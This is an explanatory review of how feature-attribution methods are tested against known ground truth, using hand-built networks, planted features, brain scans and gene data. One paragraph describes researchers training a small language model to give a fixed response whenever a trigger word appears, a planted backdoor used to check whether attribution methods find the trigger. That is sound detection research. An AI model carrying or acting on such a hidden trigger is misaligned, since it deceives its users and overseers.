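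They also applied the method to NTL9, a 39-residue protein fragment, with one bead per residue. In the trained model, they swapped the identity of two residues, one at a time, and the scores indicated weaker contacts around the swapped residue and sometimes further away. Laboratory experiments had already shown that both residues help keep the protein folded. However, the swap changes only the model's input, so checking the size of these effects would take new atomistic simulations of the mutants.

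In *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2025) had no reference for the strength of an interaction, because chemists do not agree on how to define it when other atoms are nearby. For energy predictions, bonded nitrogen atoms had the strongest interactions of all atom pairs in one type of network and the weakest in another, and they could not say which result was right.

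They therefore tested whether the scores followed general principles of chemistry. One such principle is that properties of a whole molecule, such as the energy of its highest occupied orbital, should depend on longer-range interactions than properties that add up from its parts. The scores were consistent with this principle. In one type of network, the range was about 7 ångströms for the orbital energy and 4 for the total energy.

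Another principle is that interactions should weaken as a power of distance, but in most of the networks they weakened exponentially. Esders and colleagues trace this to the design of the networks, because the number of walks between two atoms falls exponentially with distance. Since the strength of an interaction is a sum over walks, part of the exponential weakening would appear whatever the network had learned.

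They then tested whether implausible scores predict failed simulations. They trained five networks on a small peptide and ran 30 simulations with each. They counted a simulation as failed if the energy left a reasonable range, which usually meant the molecule had broken apart.

| Layers | Reach of each layer (Å) | Error in forces (kcal/mol/Å) | Failed simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 22 of 30 |
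| 2 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.14 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | 11 of 30 |

The one-layer and two-layer networks had the same error on test data, but simulations usually failed with the one-layer network and never with the two-layer network. In the one-layer network, interactions stopped weakening beyond about 5 ångströms. Two other networks each had three layers that could reach across the whole molecule, and their errors in the forces were similar, at 0.163 and 0.159. One contained a function that makes interactions fade with distance, and 1 of its 30 simulations failed. In the network without that function, interactions grew stronger again at long distances, and 24 of 30 simulations failed.

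In these cases the scores pointed to a real fault that the test error had missed. The failures are independent evidence of this fault because the method does not use them to compute the scores. But Esders and colleagues tested only seven networks and deliberately gave some of them extreme settings, so an experienced chemist might have guessed from the settings alone which ones would fail. The scores were also less helpful for the five-layer network, which failed even though its interactions weakened with distance. Esders and colleagues hypothesize that it failed because its interactions depended too strongly on the surrounding atoms.

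## Test models whose reasoning is known

When an attribution misses the features that determine the labels, the model may not be using those features. Researchers can rule this out by setting the model's weights by hand, measuring how its output responds to changes in its input, or altering the training data until no model can be accurate without a chosen feature. Each approach tries to establish which features the model uses, and each has a different limitation.

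### A network that counts coloured pixels

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) first showed in *AttributionLab* that designing the data does not ensure that a model uses the intended features. They trained a network on images with objects in the centre and near the edge, all designed to affect the label. The network was 100% accurate on its training data but used only the objects near the edge.

They therefore designed the network too. Their images contain patches of several colours on a dark grey background, and the task is to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels. For a whole number x, the function

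s_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. So ReLU(s_{N−1}(x) − s_N(x)) is 1 only when x equals N. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. The network adds up one such detector for each, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally. Pixels of the colour in question raise its score, and pixels of the other patch colours lower it.

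Zhang and colleagues counted a method as failing if its agreement with these pixels, measured by the F1 score, was below 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline, (0, 0, 0), but passed with the actual background colour, (20, 20, 20). DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. LIME's result depended on which software divided the image into segments.

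Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to check the tests that people use when they have no ground truth. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in order of their scores, and deletion removes them in that order. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output correlates with the sum of their scores. The team ranked the attribution methods by each test and by the known answer, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did this for one network that ignores colours it wasn't designed to handle, and for another with extra, randomly connected channels that respond to those colours, to imitate how erratically trained networks respond to unfamiliar images.

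| Test | Correlation, unknown colours ignored | Correlation, erratic response to unknown colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the erratic network, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the correct one. Zhang and colleagues blame unfamiliar inputs. This explains the difference between the columns, but not why the correlation for insertion was only 0.42 without such inputs. The correlations are also imprecise because there were few methods to rank.

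### Unit tests for attribution methods

Programmers use unit tests to check one small piece of behaviour at a time. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods the same way, using small hand-built networks that each have one kind of behaviour, such as computing a weighted sum or letting one input cancel another. They obtained most of the reference scores by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the error of some of the attributions, where 0 is perfect. The last row uses a different error measure.

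| Behaviour | Attribution method | Error, hand-built network | Error, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| One input cancels another | Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| One input cancels another | Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Logical "or" | Input times gradient | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Some inputs cannot affect the class | DeepLIFT | 62.915 | 0.002 |

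Most methods had larger errors on the trained networks, which Lee and colleagues expected because those networks had not learned the rules exactly. The exceptions were gradient-based methods. When one input cancels another in the hand-built network, the output of the neuron between them drops to zero, and so does its gradient. These methods then give both inputs a score of zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, some of which stay active.

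The large DeepLIFT error came from a software fault. In that network, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class. The final softmax step, which converts the scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them, so those inputs cannot affect the result, but DeepLIFT still gave them high scores. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which did not apply a normalisation step where the method's inventors had recommended. Moving the step to the recommended place reduced the error to zero. On the trained networks the error was only 0.002, so a test without hand-built networks would have missed the fault.

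### Fourteen molecule detectors

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand so that each detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds, in real molecules. The motifs come from a list of 4,860 patterns common in biologically active compounds. None of the chosen motifs contains a ring, because standard networks of this type cannot recognise rings in general, and none contains an alcohol or a primary amine.

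Each atom i has a list of numbers x_i that encodes its element and how many hydrogens it carries, and each bond has a list e_ij that encodes its type. The message from atom i to atom j is

m_ij = ReLU(x_iᵀ W_from) ⊙ ReLU(x_jᵀ W_to) ⊙ ReLU(e_ijᵀ W_e)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A message is therefore zero unless the sender, the receiver and the bond all fit. The receiving atom adds up its messages and a constant b:

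z_j = ReLU(b + Σ m_ij)

One detector detects a nitrogen with single bonds to at least four carbons. Its W_from selects carbon, its W_to selects nitrogen and its W_e selects single bonds, so each carbon with a single bond to the nitrogen sends it a message of 1. With b = −3, the output is 1 for four carbons and 0 for three. Later layers combine such detectors to detect larger patterns, and the largest motif requires seven layers.

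Matuszek and colleagues checked the networks on molecules from PubChem, a public database. For each motif, they sampled up to 5 million each of molecules that contain it, molecules that don't, and molecules that lack it but share at least half of its structural features. The networks classified every molecule correctly, including more than 5 million negatives for each motif. This isn't a proof, and some motifs had few positive examples. For the largest motif, the team had only 22 molecules on which to score the attribution methods.

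### Two readouts with the same answers

The last step of each network, the readout, checks whether any atom has all the required features. Let p_i be the product of atom i's final features, which is zero if any of them is missing. Matuszek and colleagues tried two readouts:

r₁ = the largest p_i in the molecule

r₂ = 1 − Π ReLU(1 − p_i), with the product taken over all atoms

Both classify every tested molecule correctly, but r₂ can't exceed 1. The table gives the AUROC for recovering the motif's atoms, averaged over the 14 networks.

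| Attribution method | Recovery with r₁ | Recovery with r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Input times gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

Changing the readout from r₁ to r₂ left every prediction the same but reduced saliency and input times gradient from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. If only one atom has all the features, r₂ simplifies to 1 − ReLU(1 − p), the function from Sundararajan and colleagues' example, whose gradient is zero once p reaches 1. With r₁, the gradient is nonzero, but only for the atom with the largest product. If a molecule contains the motif twice, one copy therefore gets no score, which is why integrated gradients did slightly worse with r₁.

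PGExplainer and GNNExplainer failed on every motif except one of the smallest. PGExplainer scores a bond from its two atoms' last-layer values. In these networks, most atoms have zeros there whether or not they belong to the motif, so PGExplainer cannot distinguish many of the bonds. The team tried 50,000 combinations of GNNExplainer settings on one molecule with a simple motif, and none gave a correct explanation.

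### Scores that leak to other atoms

With r₂, integrated gradients ranked every motif atom above every other atom in all the tested molecules for 11 of the 14 motifs. For one of the other three, which contains a nitrogen attached to two ethyl groups, the ranking was perfect in only 85% of molecules. In one failure, the nitrogen was also attached to a methyl group outside the motif, and the methyl carbon scored higher than some of the motif's atoms. Deleting this carbon does not change the prediction.

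The error comes from the path that integrated gradients follows from the zero baseline to the molecule. When every input is at a fraction α of its full value, each message is α³, because it is a product of three inputs. The detector for four carbons then gives ReLU(4α³ − 3), which is zero until α reaches about 0.91. Beyond that point, increasing the input for any of the four carbons, including the one outside the motif, raises the detector's output. Near the end of the path, this increase affects the network's output, so integrated gradients assigns credit to the carbon outside the motif.

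A smaller example shows how two models can agree on every real input and still get different scores. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and compare

f = x₁

g = x₁ · min(1, x₁ + x₂)

When the inputs are 0 or 1, f and g both equal x₁, so x₂ has no effect. Between those values, g does depend on x₂. Its derivative with respect to x₂ at (α, α) is α when α is below ½ and zero when α is above ½. This derivative averages 1/8 along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 7/8 and 1/8 for g, compared with 1 and 0 for f. Shapley values with a zero baseline are 1 and 0 for both functions, because they depend only on the functions' values at inputs of 0 and 1.

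Matuszek and colleagues built a network that exploits this effect. It detects a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another atom. Their original network for this motif has one layer, and integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules. The new network has six layers, four of which only pass the signals along. These four layers multiply each atom's signal by signals from its neighbours, and every atom with a neighbour has those signals. The new network detects the motif as reliably, but integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules. Its average AUROC was still 0.97, so the problem is hard to see from the average alone.

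Whether this counts as an error depends on which inputs the researcher considers. Sundararajan and colleagues required a method to give equal scores to any two networks with equal outputs on all inputs. Integrated gradients meets this requirement, because the two networks here differ on the fractional inputs along its path. But no molecule has fractional atoms, so the scores would mislead a chemist who wants to know which atoms the prediction depends on. A researcher who sets the weights by hand knows everything the network computes, but still has to decide which inputs to consider before listing the drivers.

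### What a failure on a hand-built network proves

The main objection to these tests is that hand-built networks are unlike the ones people train. In the hand-built networks, a few neurons implement each rule, the outputs switch abruptly, and most of the values in the last layer are zero. In the XAI-Units results, the error of input times gradient was about 50 times as large on the hand-built "or" network as on the trained one. Failure rates on hand-built networks are therefore weak evidence about failure rates on trained networks.

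The researchers who build these test models mostly acknowledge their limits. Lee and colleagues accept that their results may not represent real-world performance. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank methods, and say it can't show how common a fault is in ordinary networks. They propose using it for diagnosis, because a failure proves that a fault exists and the known weights let a researcher find its cause, as happened with the carbon outside the motif.

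Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful for a class of models only if its agreement with the ground truth exceeds a chosen threshold on every model in the class. A single failure therefore refutes a claim of faithfulness, but passing on one model does not show that the method would pass on the others. A failure counts only if the hand-built network belongs to the class the method is supposed to cover, so Zhang and colleagues used conventional layers and gave one network 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard image classifier.

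Matuszek and colleagues also hand-built a network with a more conventional design, which detects whether a molecule contains both a fluorine attached to another atom and a carbonyl group. It classified a million molecules without error, but no attribution method identified the relevant atoms well. Saliency had the highest AUROC, 0.79, and integrated gradients had 0.71. Integrated gradients did about as badly on networks that McCloskey and colleagues trained on a similar rule, but those networks used shortcuts. The hand-built network has no shortcut, so attribution can be this poor even without one.

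One cause is that the network encodes oxygen as a row of zeros. Replacing an oxygen with the zero baseline changes nothing in the later layers, so integrated gradients gives it a score of zero. That score accurately describes the network's response to the baseline, but it does not show whether the network depends on the oxygen.

The conventional network also shows why a faithful method can fail the outlier test from B-XAIC, which requires even scores when a molecule has no driver. Integrated gradients passed on every negative molecule for the other 14 networks, but on only 15% for the conventional one. Many negative molecules contain one of the two required groups. That group raises the network's output, though not enough for a positive answer, so a faithful method should score it higher than the other atoms.

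### Birds with missing parts

Researchers can measure what a trained network uses by changing its input. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth drew artificial birds whose species depends on five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They define a part's importance as the drop in the network's score for the bird's species when they redraw the same bird without that part.

The computer removes a bird part by redrawing the scene with whatever was behind the part now visible, which avoids the unnatural hole that removing something from a photograph usually leaves. Hesse and colleagues also included incomplete birds in the 50,000 training images, so the network is familiar with them. The label for an incomplete bird gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

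They call the resulting importance values an estimate of the ground truth because the calculation treats each part separately. Their birds' parts allow 2,592 combinations, but only 50 of these, picked at random, are species. After one part is removed, the remaining four would usually fit only one species, so a network that had learned the task perfectly could name the bird just as confidently without its beak. Each part might then seem unimportant when tested alone, as either of two sufficient motifs does in a graph. Matuszek and colleagues avoid this by listing every atom of every copy of the motif, which they can do because they know the rule.

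Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. They checked how well each method ranked parts by importance, whether it found all the important parts, and whether its scores changed when it explained a different species. All the methods were weak at ranking. Among the methods that work with any network, integrated gradients had the best overall average.

That result helps answer the worry that a reference based on removing parts will favour methods that also remove parts of the input. LIME and RISE both do this, and integrated gradients beat them. RISE hides random areas of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the output each one produces. But neither LIME nor RISE removes whole parts as Hesse and colleagues do. A method that did would match the reference exactly, so its perfect score would be meaningless.

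### From birds to tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted the birds to other kinds of data in September 2026. They turned each bird into a black-and-white silhouette, then into a time series by tracing the outline and recording its distance from the centre. To remove a wing from the time series, they removed it from the picture and traced the outline again, measuring from the same centre. For tables, they lowered one input by a hundredth.

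They tested nine methods, though not all on every type of data. The table gives each method's overlap with the reference, where 1 is perfect. LORE explains a prediction with a small set of rules, and the two versions of T-SHAP calculate Shapley values for sections of a time series.

| Attribution method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
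| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | not tested | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | not tested | 0.424 | not tested |
| T-SHAP, regions | not tested | 0.386 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |

The choice of reference nearly guarantees the gradient a high score, here 0.980. The reference measures how much the output changes when an input drops by 0.01. For a smooth function, that change is about 0.01 times the derivative, so the reference is close to the gradient.

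The product x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3) shows how much this choice matters. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.03, and lowering x₂ by 0.01 reduces it by 0.02, so their shares of the total are 0.6 and 0.4. Saliency scores of 3 and 2 have the same shares and get a perfect overlap of 1, while the equal scores from integrated gradients get 0.9. If the reference instead set each input to zero, both shares would be 0.5, and integrated gradients would get 1 and saliency 0.9. A method scores higher when it makes the same comparison as the reference, whether or not that comparison involves removing anything.

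The time-series results can't show whether methods that perturb the input suit sequences particularly well, because every method Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested on time series perturbs the input, and so does the reference. They take RISE's lead as a sign that such methods do suit sequences, but Kernel SHAP also perturbs the input and had almost no overlap with the reference, so perturbation alone doesn't guarantee a good score.

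On silhouettes, the ranking of the methods depends on which score is used. LIME had the lowest overlap but the highest AUROC, 0.93, while the three gradient-based methods had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56. LIME and Kernel SHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background and raises the AUROC. Their low overlap suggests that they were much worse at dividing the importance among the bird's parts.

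### Labels that leave no alternative

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, changed the training data so that a network could be accurate only by using particular features. An earlier dataset of dogs and birds shows why this takes care. The background in its images always matched the animal, and its creators expected networks to use the background. Zhou and colleagues found that networks could be accurate using the background alone, the animal alone or both.

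Their own procedure starts with photographs of two bird species:

1. Keep each photograph's label with probability r and swap it otherwise. If r is ½, the bird in the picture says nothing about the new label.
2. Change part of every photograph with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring an area.
3. Train a network on the result.
4. Measure the share of the attribution that falls on the area where the change can appear.

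When r is ½, a network that doesn't use the change will on average be right at most half the time. The probability that it gets 95% of 200 test photographs right by luck is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. The area also matters in photographs without the change, because the absence of the change is a clue.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks using five kinds of change to the images. For the 70 networks that were more than 95% accurate, the share of attribution on the changed area should have been close to 1, but none of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 0.69 when the area covered 40% of the image, compared with 0.40 for random scores. Watermarks were often easier to detect when present than when absent. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so relied more on the change, the share usually rose only slightly or erratically.

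A share of 1 may be too strict a standard for some of the changes. A network might detect an unusually bright area by comparing it with the rest of the photograph, and the surrounding pixels would then act as suppressor variables. This objection is weaker for a watermark, which has a recognisable shape of its own. High scores on a watermark need a different check, because Clark and colleagues found that watermarks receive high scores even when they are useless for the task.

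Zhou and colleagues also used text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used these articles. Some researchers explain a network's output by its attention, the weights it uses to combine words. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention.

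Lee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. In the version that responded to the trigger more reliably, feature ablation, which deletes one word at a time, assigned all of its attribution to the trigger. Shapley value sampling assigned it 67% and integrated gradients only 4%. Ablation has an advantage here because deleting the trigger switches the behaviour off. In the less reliable version, no method assigned the trigger more than 8%. The trigger may have mattered less in that version, and the test can't distinguish this from errors in the methods.

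We can be certain that a model relies on a planted feature only to the extent that its accuracy or behaviour requires it. Zhou and colleagues still recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train models that must use a known feature and check that the planned attribution method highlights it.

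## From simulated tests to explanations of real models

An attribution method that finds the features that determine the labels in simulated data has correctly explained a few models trained for the test. People mostly want explanations of other models, such as one that estimates a patient's age from a brain scan. A good test result applies to such a model only if the simulated test and the real case are alike in the ways that affect the scores.

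### Conditions for a result to carry over

The model tested on simulated data and the real model need to be similar in more than their answers, because saliency gave very different results with WOMBAT's two readouts even though the networks' answers were the same. The best check is to keep the real model's architecture and training procedure, replace only the labels, and repeat the test with several random seeds and a second architecture. If the best method differs between the two architectures, there is little reason to expect either method to do well on a third.

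The simulated inputs also need to depend on each other much as real inputs do. Independent noise makes a test too easy, because real inputs include suppressor variables and near-copies of the drivers. Researchers can avoid this by using real inputs and simulating only the labels. If they must simulate the inputs too, they can copy the correlations from the real data and check whether recovery falls.

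Real drivers may be weaker or more numerous than planted ones. In the B-XAIC benchmark, for example, every method found single atoms more easily than rings. A researcher can plant more and weaker drivers until the attribution method no longer recovers them, then check whether the real model relies on a few inputs or many. If removing any small group of inputs hardly changes the real model's predictions, a test with one strong driver is a poor guide to how well the method works on that model.

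Finally, the researcher must be able to choose the method's settings without knowing the answer. In AttributionLab, integrated gradients needed the true background colour as its baseline, which the researchers knew because they had made the images. In a fair test, the researcher fixes the settings on one group of simulated tasks and reports results on another. Sometimes the researcher can choose a baseline based on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a language model that learned to fill in hidden words. The baseline is the placeholder for a hidden word, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. Models that only predict the next word have no such baseline, because they never learned to treat a zero or a padding symbol that way.

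### What a pass and a failure are worth

As with the hand-built networks, one clear failure refutes the claim that a method is reliable in general, while a pass shows only that it can work. How much either result should change our beliefs about a real model depends on how easy and how natural the test is.

Suppose half of all attribution methods are reliable on the real models of interest. The table uses invented pass rates to calculate the probability that a method is reliable given its test result.

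| Kind of test | Reliable methods that pass | Unreliable methods that pass | Probability of being reliable after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Easy but unnatural | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| Demanding | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

Passing the easy test raises the probability that a method is reliable only from 50% to 61%, while failing it cuts the probability to 11%. With a demanding test, which few unreliable methods would pass, a pass and a failure change the probability by nearly the same amount.

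The middle row covers the objection that a method may fail on a hand-built network only because the test is unnatural. The same objection applies to other simulated tests. Such a failure lowers the probability only from 50% to 43%. To find out whether the objection applies, a researcher can look for the cause of the failure, remove the unnatural feature and run the test again. If the method still fails, the objection is much weaker. If it passes, the question is whether real models share that feature.

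### Brain scans with constructed targets

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) avoided unnatural images by using about 45,000 real brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and changing only what the networks had to predict.

Brain measurements are correlated, so a network trained to predict the volume of the hippocampus could estimate it from the fluid-filled ventricles, and nobody could tell whether a high attribution score on the ventricles was a mistake. The team therefore predicted each measurement from the main patterns of variation in other brain regions, subtracted the prediction, and trained networks to predict the remainder. When they blanked out the target region, the networks' accuracy fell to almost nothing.

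They also invented two diseases. A person had the first disease if the area of one fold of the cortex was above the 60th percentile and the volume of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, was at or below the 40th. This gave 7,407 patients and 21,839 controls. Another task was to predict total white-matter lesion volume, with a map of each person's lesions as the reference.

The two methods most common in brain research did badly. Grad-CAM often failed to rank the right region in its top three, and layer-wise relevance propagation, with its usual rules, highlighted regions far from the target. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the scan 20 times and averages the gradients. It placed a significantly larger share of its scores on the right region than either of the other two methods (p < 0.00001).

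Siegel and colleagues conclude that any score outside the target region must be an error of the method. That is probably too strong, because subtracting a prediction can create suppressor variables. If the target is caudate volume minus the volume predicted from head size, a good network has to estimate head size, and it will do so from other parts of the scan. Blanking out the caudate would still ruin the network's accuracy, since head size alone no longer predicts the target. Some scores outside the target region may therefore be faithful. But suppressors also affect gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, still concentrated on the target region, so suppressors can hardly explain all the false positives from relevance propagation.

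The team then ran the same methods on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and the order reversed. Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM scored well, and SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly. Someone who had tested the methods only on photographs would therefore have chosen the wrong ones for brain scans. The photographs were the weaker test because the methods were scored against the outline of the object, and a network may also use the background. The good scores on photographs may partly reflect a tendency to highlight objects.

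The simplest form of relevance propagation, input times gradient, did well on the scans. Siegel and colleagues suspect that the failure came from the more elaborate rules, which researchers had selected partly for how well they pick out objects in photographs. Some of these rules discard or play down evidence that lowers the output, which could help to outline a dog but distort the explanation of a predicted volume. The result is evidence against using those rules on brain scans, but better rules might still work.

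A similar test is possible with language models, using real text and a planted cue. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but inserting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, showing that the model used the name. The paper then tested whether attribution methods scored this name higher than random names in the same reviews. LIME did this better than integrated gradients, and so did a new method that traces scores through the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The new method had an advantage because the team designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these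 names. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests a related task, tracing a fact to the training document it came from, with models trained on invented facts. Using a different loss to compute the gradients, and counting only the top-scoring words in each document instead of averaging all of them, raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

### Planted motifs and breast cancer genes

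*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) tests four attribution methods on simulated graphs and then applies them to real gene data. The simulated graphs had 8 to 12 nodes, with a signal planted in one of four arrangements: a single node, a hub and its neighbours, a connected group of five nodes (a "pathway"), or a chain of five nodes along which the signal grows. The networks classified every test graph correctly.

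For the real data, the team trained a network of the same design to tell 1,109 breast tumour samples from 113 normal tissue samples. The graph linked proteins known to interact, and the inputs were the activity levels of their genes. The network's balanced accuracy was 89.7%. As a reference, the team used four well-known cancer genes (TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC), each with its direct neighbours in the graph. The enrichment in the table is the average score in such a neighbourhood divided by the average score elsewhere, and the ranges cover the four genes.

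| Method | Share on planted hub | Share on planted pathway | Enrichment, cancer genes | AUROC, cancer genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.73 | 4.4–11.2 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.6–2.9 | 0.37–0.39 |
| Saliency | 0.77 | 0.46 | 2.0–2.8 | 0.56–0.60 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.35–0.36 |

The simulated results would not have predicted two of the findings on real data. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation were almost tied on the simulated graphs, but on the real data enrichment was three to seven times as high for integrated gradients as for relevance propagation. GNNExplainer gave its top score to a planted node in every simulated hub graph, but on the real data it scored the neighbourhoods of the cancer genes far below the rest of the network.

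Integrated gradients had the highest enrichment but the lowest AUROC, so whether its success carried over depends on the measure. This can happen when a few genes have very large scores. For example, if one of ten neighbours scores 100 and the other nine score 0, while every gene elsewhere scores 1, the enrichment is 10 and the AUROC is 0.1.

The simulated graphs were also easier than they look. Five of the 12 nodes in a pathway graph carry the signal, so equal scores would put a share of 0.42 on them, and saliency put only 0.46 there. The planted values were also large. In the hub graphs, the neighbours had values around 2 or −2, while the background noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. A network that simply added up all 12 nodes of a pathway graph with such large planted values would classify almost perfectly. Saliency would score every node equally, but input times gradient would still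 put a share of about 0.86 on the planted nodes, because their values are larger. Some of the lead that integrated gradients and relevance propagation have over saliency may therefore come from the size of the planted values. In real gene data, the important genes need not have the most extreme values.

On the real data, integrated gradients gave each of the four cancer genes a score of zero and their neighbours high scores. Higgins and colleagues see this as a characteristic pattern of disease hubs. The zeros could also come from the method itself. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so it would return exactly zero if these genes had a value of zero in the network's input. Saliency, which does not multiply by the input, gave ESR1 and TP53 some of its higher scores. Checking the genes' input values would settle the question.

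The team then built a score that is higher for genes with this pattern and combined several methods, which placed TP53 fifth among all the proteins. The team derived the pattern from the same four genes it used to judge the score, so those genes' high ranks are partly circular. The neighbourhoods also test only plausibility, because tumours differ from normal tissue in many genes and the network may not depend on the well-known ones. Higgins and colleagues call for independent biological validation before anyone draws conclusions about mechanisms.

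### Allergens: the model or the method?

Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Residue-Level Attributions in Protein Language Models Do Not Recover Allergen Epitopes*, studied three networks that predict from a protein's amino acid sequence whether it causes allergies. All three were accurate, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97. The team compared the networks' attributions with laboratory evidence from a database of epitopes, the parts of an allergen that the immune system recognises. These epitopes covered about a quarter of the average protein. The table shows how well the attributions recovered them on 61 proteins held out of training.

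| Source of the scores | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.501 | 0.499–0.502 |
| Integrated gradients, classifier on a fixed protein language model | 0.476 | 0.443–0.511 |
| Removing one amino acid at a time, same classifier | 0.496 | 0.480–0.511 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepPlantAllergy | 0.524 | 0.480–0.565 |
| Output trained directly to predict epitopes | 0.634 | 0.594–0.672 |

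For the classifier on the fixed language model, the evidence suggests that the poor match with epitopes comes mainly from the model. Yao and colleagues hid the 40% of amino acids with the highest integrated gradients scores, and the predicted probability of being an allergen fell by 0.238 on average. When they hid the same number at random, it rose by 0.023. So the method had found amino acids that mattered to the classifier, but they were not especially likely to lie in epitopes. They also replaced each amino acid in turn with each of the 19 others, and changes inside epitopes affected the prediction no more than changes outside.

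Allergens and harmless proteins in the training data probably differ in many ways besides their epitopes, such as overall composition, and any of these differences could be enough for the classifier to predict accurately without finding the epitopes. Training the network to also predict epitopes did not make it a better classifier.

The method may still be part of the problem. In the masking test, integrated gradients did better than chance, but it might still have missed many of the amino acids that the classifier used. Hiding 40% of a protein also produces a strange input, and the team chose that percentage because it gave the best result on proteins from the same set. They ran the test on only one of the three classifiers. The reference is also incomplete, because nobody has mapped every epitope and the database entries the team used leave out epitopes that form only when the protein folds.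 It does contain some real information, since otherwise the output trained on epitopes could not have reached 0.634.

The team could run a simulated test with the same proteins and network, but label each protein by whether it contains a certain short sequence. If integrated gradients recovered that sequence, its failure on the epitopes would more likely be due to what the classifier had learned.

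### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some limits on attribution methods apply regardless of the benchmark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

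The problem occurs even with a single input. With x = 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0), however the function behaves near 1. The functions in the table are linear between the values shown.

| Function | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score at x = 1 | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Output rises |
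| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| D | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Output rises |

A rejected loan applicant who sees a score of 1 for income cannot tell whether earning a little more would help, hurt or make no difference.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for many inputs. Pick any behaviour of the model near the example, and any score for the input in question. Some model has both. It follows that if a user tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart from the scores alone, then

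specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

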